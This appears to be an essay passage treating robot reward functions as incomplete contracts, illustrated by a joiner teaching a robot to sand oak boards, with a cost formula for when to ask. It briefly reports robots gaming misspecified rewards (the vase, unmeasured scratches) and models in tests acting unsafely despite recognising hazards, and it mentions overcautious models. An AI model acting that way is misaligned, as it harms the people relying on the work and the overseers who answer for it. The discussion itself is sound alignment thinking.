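People have never managed to write complete instructions for one another. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a robot's reward function to a contract. Economists have long recognised that contracts leave things out because people cannot foresee every situation, describing the ones they can foresee takes time, and a court could not check some of the things the parties care about.

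"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" uses the example of a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function does not mention vases. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round it. The worker's contract does not mention vases either, but it carries many unstated terms, which the worker has learned from living in a society and which courts and customs enforce. British law makes one such term explicit. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, every contract for a trader to provide a service to a consumer includes a promise to use reasonable care and skill. The Act does not list what careful joiners do, so a court may have to rely on evidence from other joiners.

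Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on the economics of pay. If an employer pays strictly for what is easy to measure, workers may neglect everything else, so a weaker incentive can produce better work. Jin and colleagues' reward for fitting windows carries the same risk because it did not account for scratches. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building machines that can fill such gaps as people do, by predicting what the community would approve of.

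Many engineers would reply that better models will infer what people mean, so nobody will have to spell it out. They are partly right. The recordings of 100 boards could not separate the joiner's three possible intentions, but a model trained on a lot of writing about woodworking would start out treating some as more likely than others. Its training text contains many instructions to sand until smooth and few to stop after two passes regardless of the result. In Bayes' rule, this training supplies the prior, $P(h)$, and a strong enough prior can make up for ambiguous recordings. π0.7's response to the request about soup is a small example of a robot working out an unstated meaning.

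Better inference will not solve every problem, though. In most of the unsafe episodes in Alt's tests, the models had already recognised the hazard, so they did not fail for lack of understanding. In other cases there is no intention to infer, because the customer has never thought about the backs of the cupboards, for example. Intentions can also conflict. The customer may want the table on Friday while the joiner wants the oil to dry until Monday, and knowing exactly what each wants would not determine whose wish should prevail. People settle such cases with norms about who decides what and who pays if it goes wrong.

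The argument that a trade's standards are beyond machines seems too strong, so a machine might learn these norms as well. The two views would then differ mainly over whether the machine should predict what this user wants or what everyone with a stake in the job could reasonably expect. The second is harder to predict but closer to what we ask of a tradesperson. It also leaves a practical difficulty, because a joiner who fills a gap in the instructions badly may lose the customer or have to redo the work, whereas a robot has nothing to lose. Somebody else has to answer for the robot's choices, and that person will want to know which gaps it fills without asking.

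The incomplete-contract argument is right that no specification will cover everything, but the gaps can shrink. A robot that understands why people sand boards needs fewer instructions, and those it still needs will increasingly be about unusual cases and when to consult someone.

### Sanding the boards, channel by channel

Suppose the joiner now wants a robot to sand a new batch of oak. Most of the boards are for the top of a dining table, and a few are for the backs of cupboards.

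She starts with about 30 demonstrations, using a sander that records force. She includes a rough board, a slightly warped one, one with a knot, and two cupboard backs, so that the number of passes varies for good reasons. She also moves the lamp between boards so that its position does not predict when she stops.

Then she explains what the recordings cannot show. The table is for a family with small children, so the edges must not leave splinters. The boards with a chalk cross are cupboard backs and need only one pass.

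To show the finish she wants, she photographs a good board under low-angle light, which makes scratches visible. Since a camera may miss roughness that a hand would feel, she also leaves a finished board for the robot to touch with its fingertip sensors. She scores each recording from one to five and notes why she marked any down, so that a penalty for a gouge isn't mistaken for a penalty for slowness.

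She watches the robot sand its first ten boards and takes over when it tips the sander at an edge. She then has it sand another edge to check that the correction worked. She also sets a few rules for every job. The robot must stop if a person comes within reach or the dust extractor fails, and it must never leave a table board thinner than 18 millimetres. Separate sensors trigger both stops, so stopping does not depend on the robot's interpretation of the scene.

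*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026), a system for teaching robots without retraining their models, suggests how to store all this in a form that the joiner can check. It uses GPT-6 Astra to turn a few demonstrations into skills, each with a written goal, the conditions in which it applies, a strategy, a test of success and some ways to recover. The robot works out the exact movements for each scene. The system succeeded in 99.9 per cent of attempts on a standard set of simulated tasks and 92.4 per cent when the researchers varied the conditions. It finds each goal by looking for what several demonstrations have in common, which would not have helped with the original 100 boards, because they all had two passes. But the joiner could see "two passes" in the stored goal and change it.

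That leaves the question of when the robot should stop and ask. If it estimates that its best guess is acceptable with probability $p$, a wrong guess costs $L$ and an interruption costs $c$, it should ask when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose a question costs £2 of the joiner's time. For a table board worth £60, the robot should ask if its estimated chance of being wrong is above about 3 per cent. For a cupboard back worth £8, it should ask only if the chance is above 25 per cent. This keeps it from asking about every board, which would make it as useless as an overcautious model. Since it can't put wood back, it should make the smaller number of passes before asking whether to make more.

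The formula depends on the robot estimating its own uncertainty accurately. Joiners often pencil marks on boards to show which ones belong side by side. A robot that had seen only unmarked boards might classify the marks as dirt with 99 per cent confidence and sand them off without asking. The joiner therefore adds a rule that the robot must stop, however confident it is, if it finds any writing, metal or repair that was not in the demonstrations or her instructions. The robot will sometimes stop for a smudge, but when it stops for something important, her answer should go into the specification with a picture of the board, because it provides information that another hundred ordinary boards would not.
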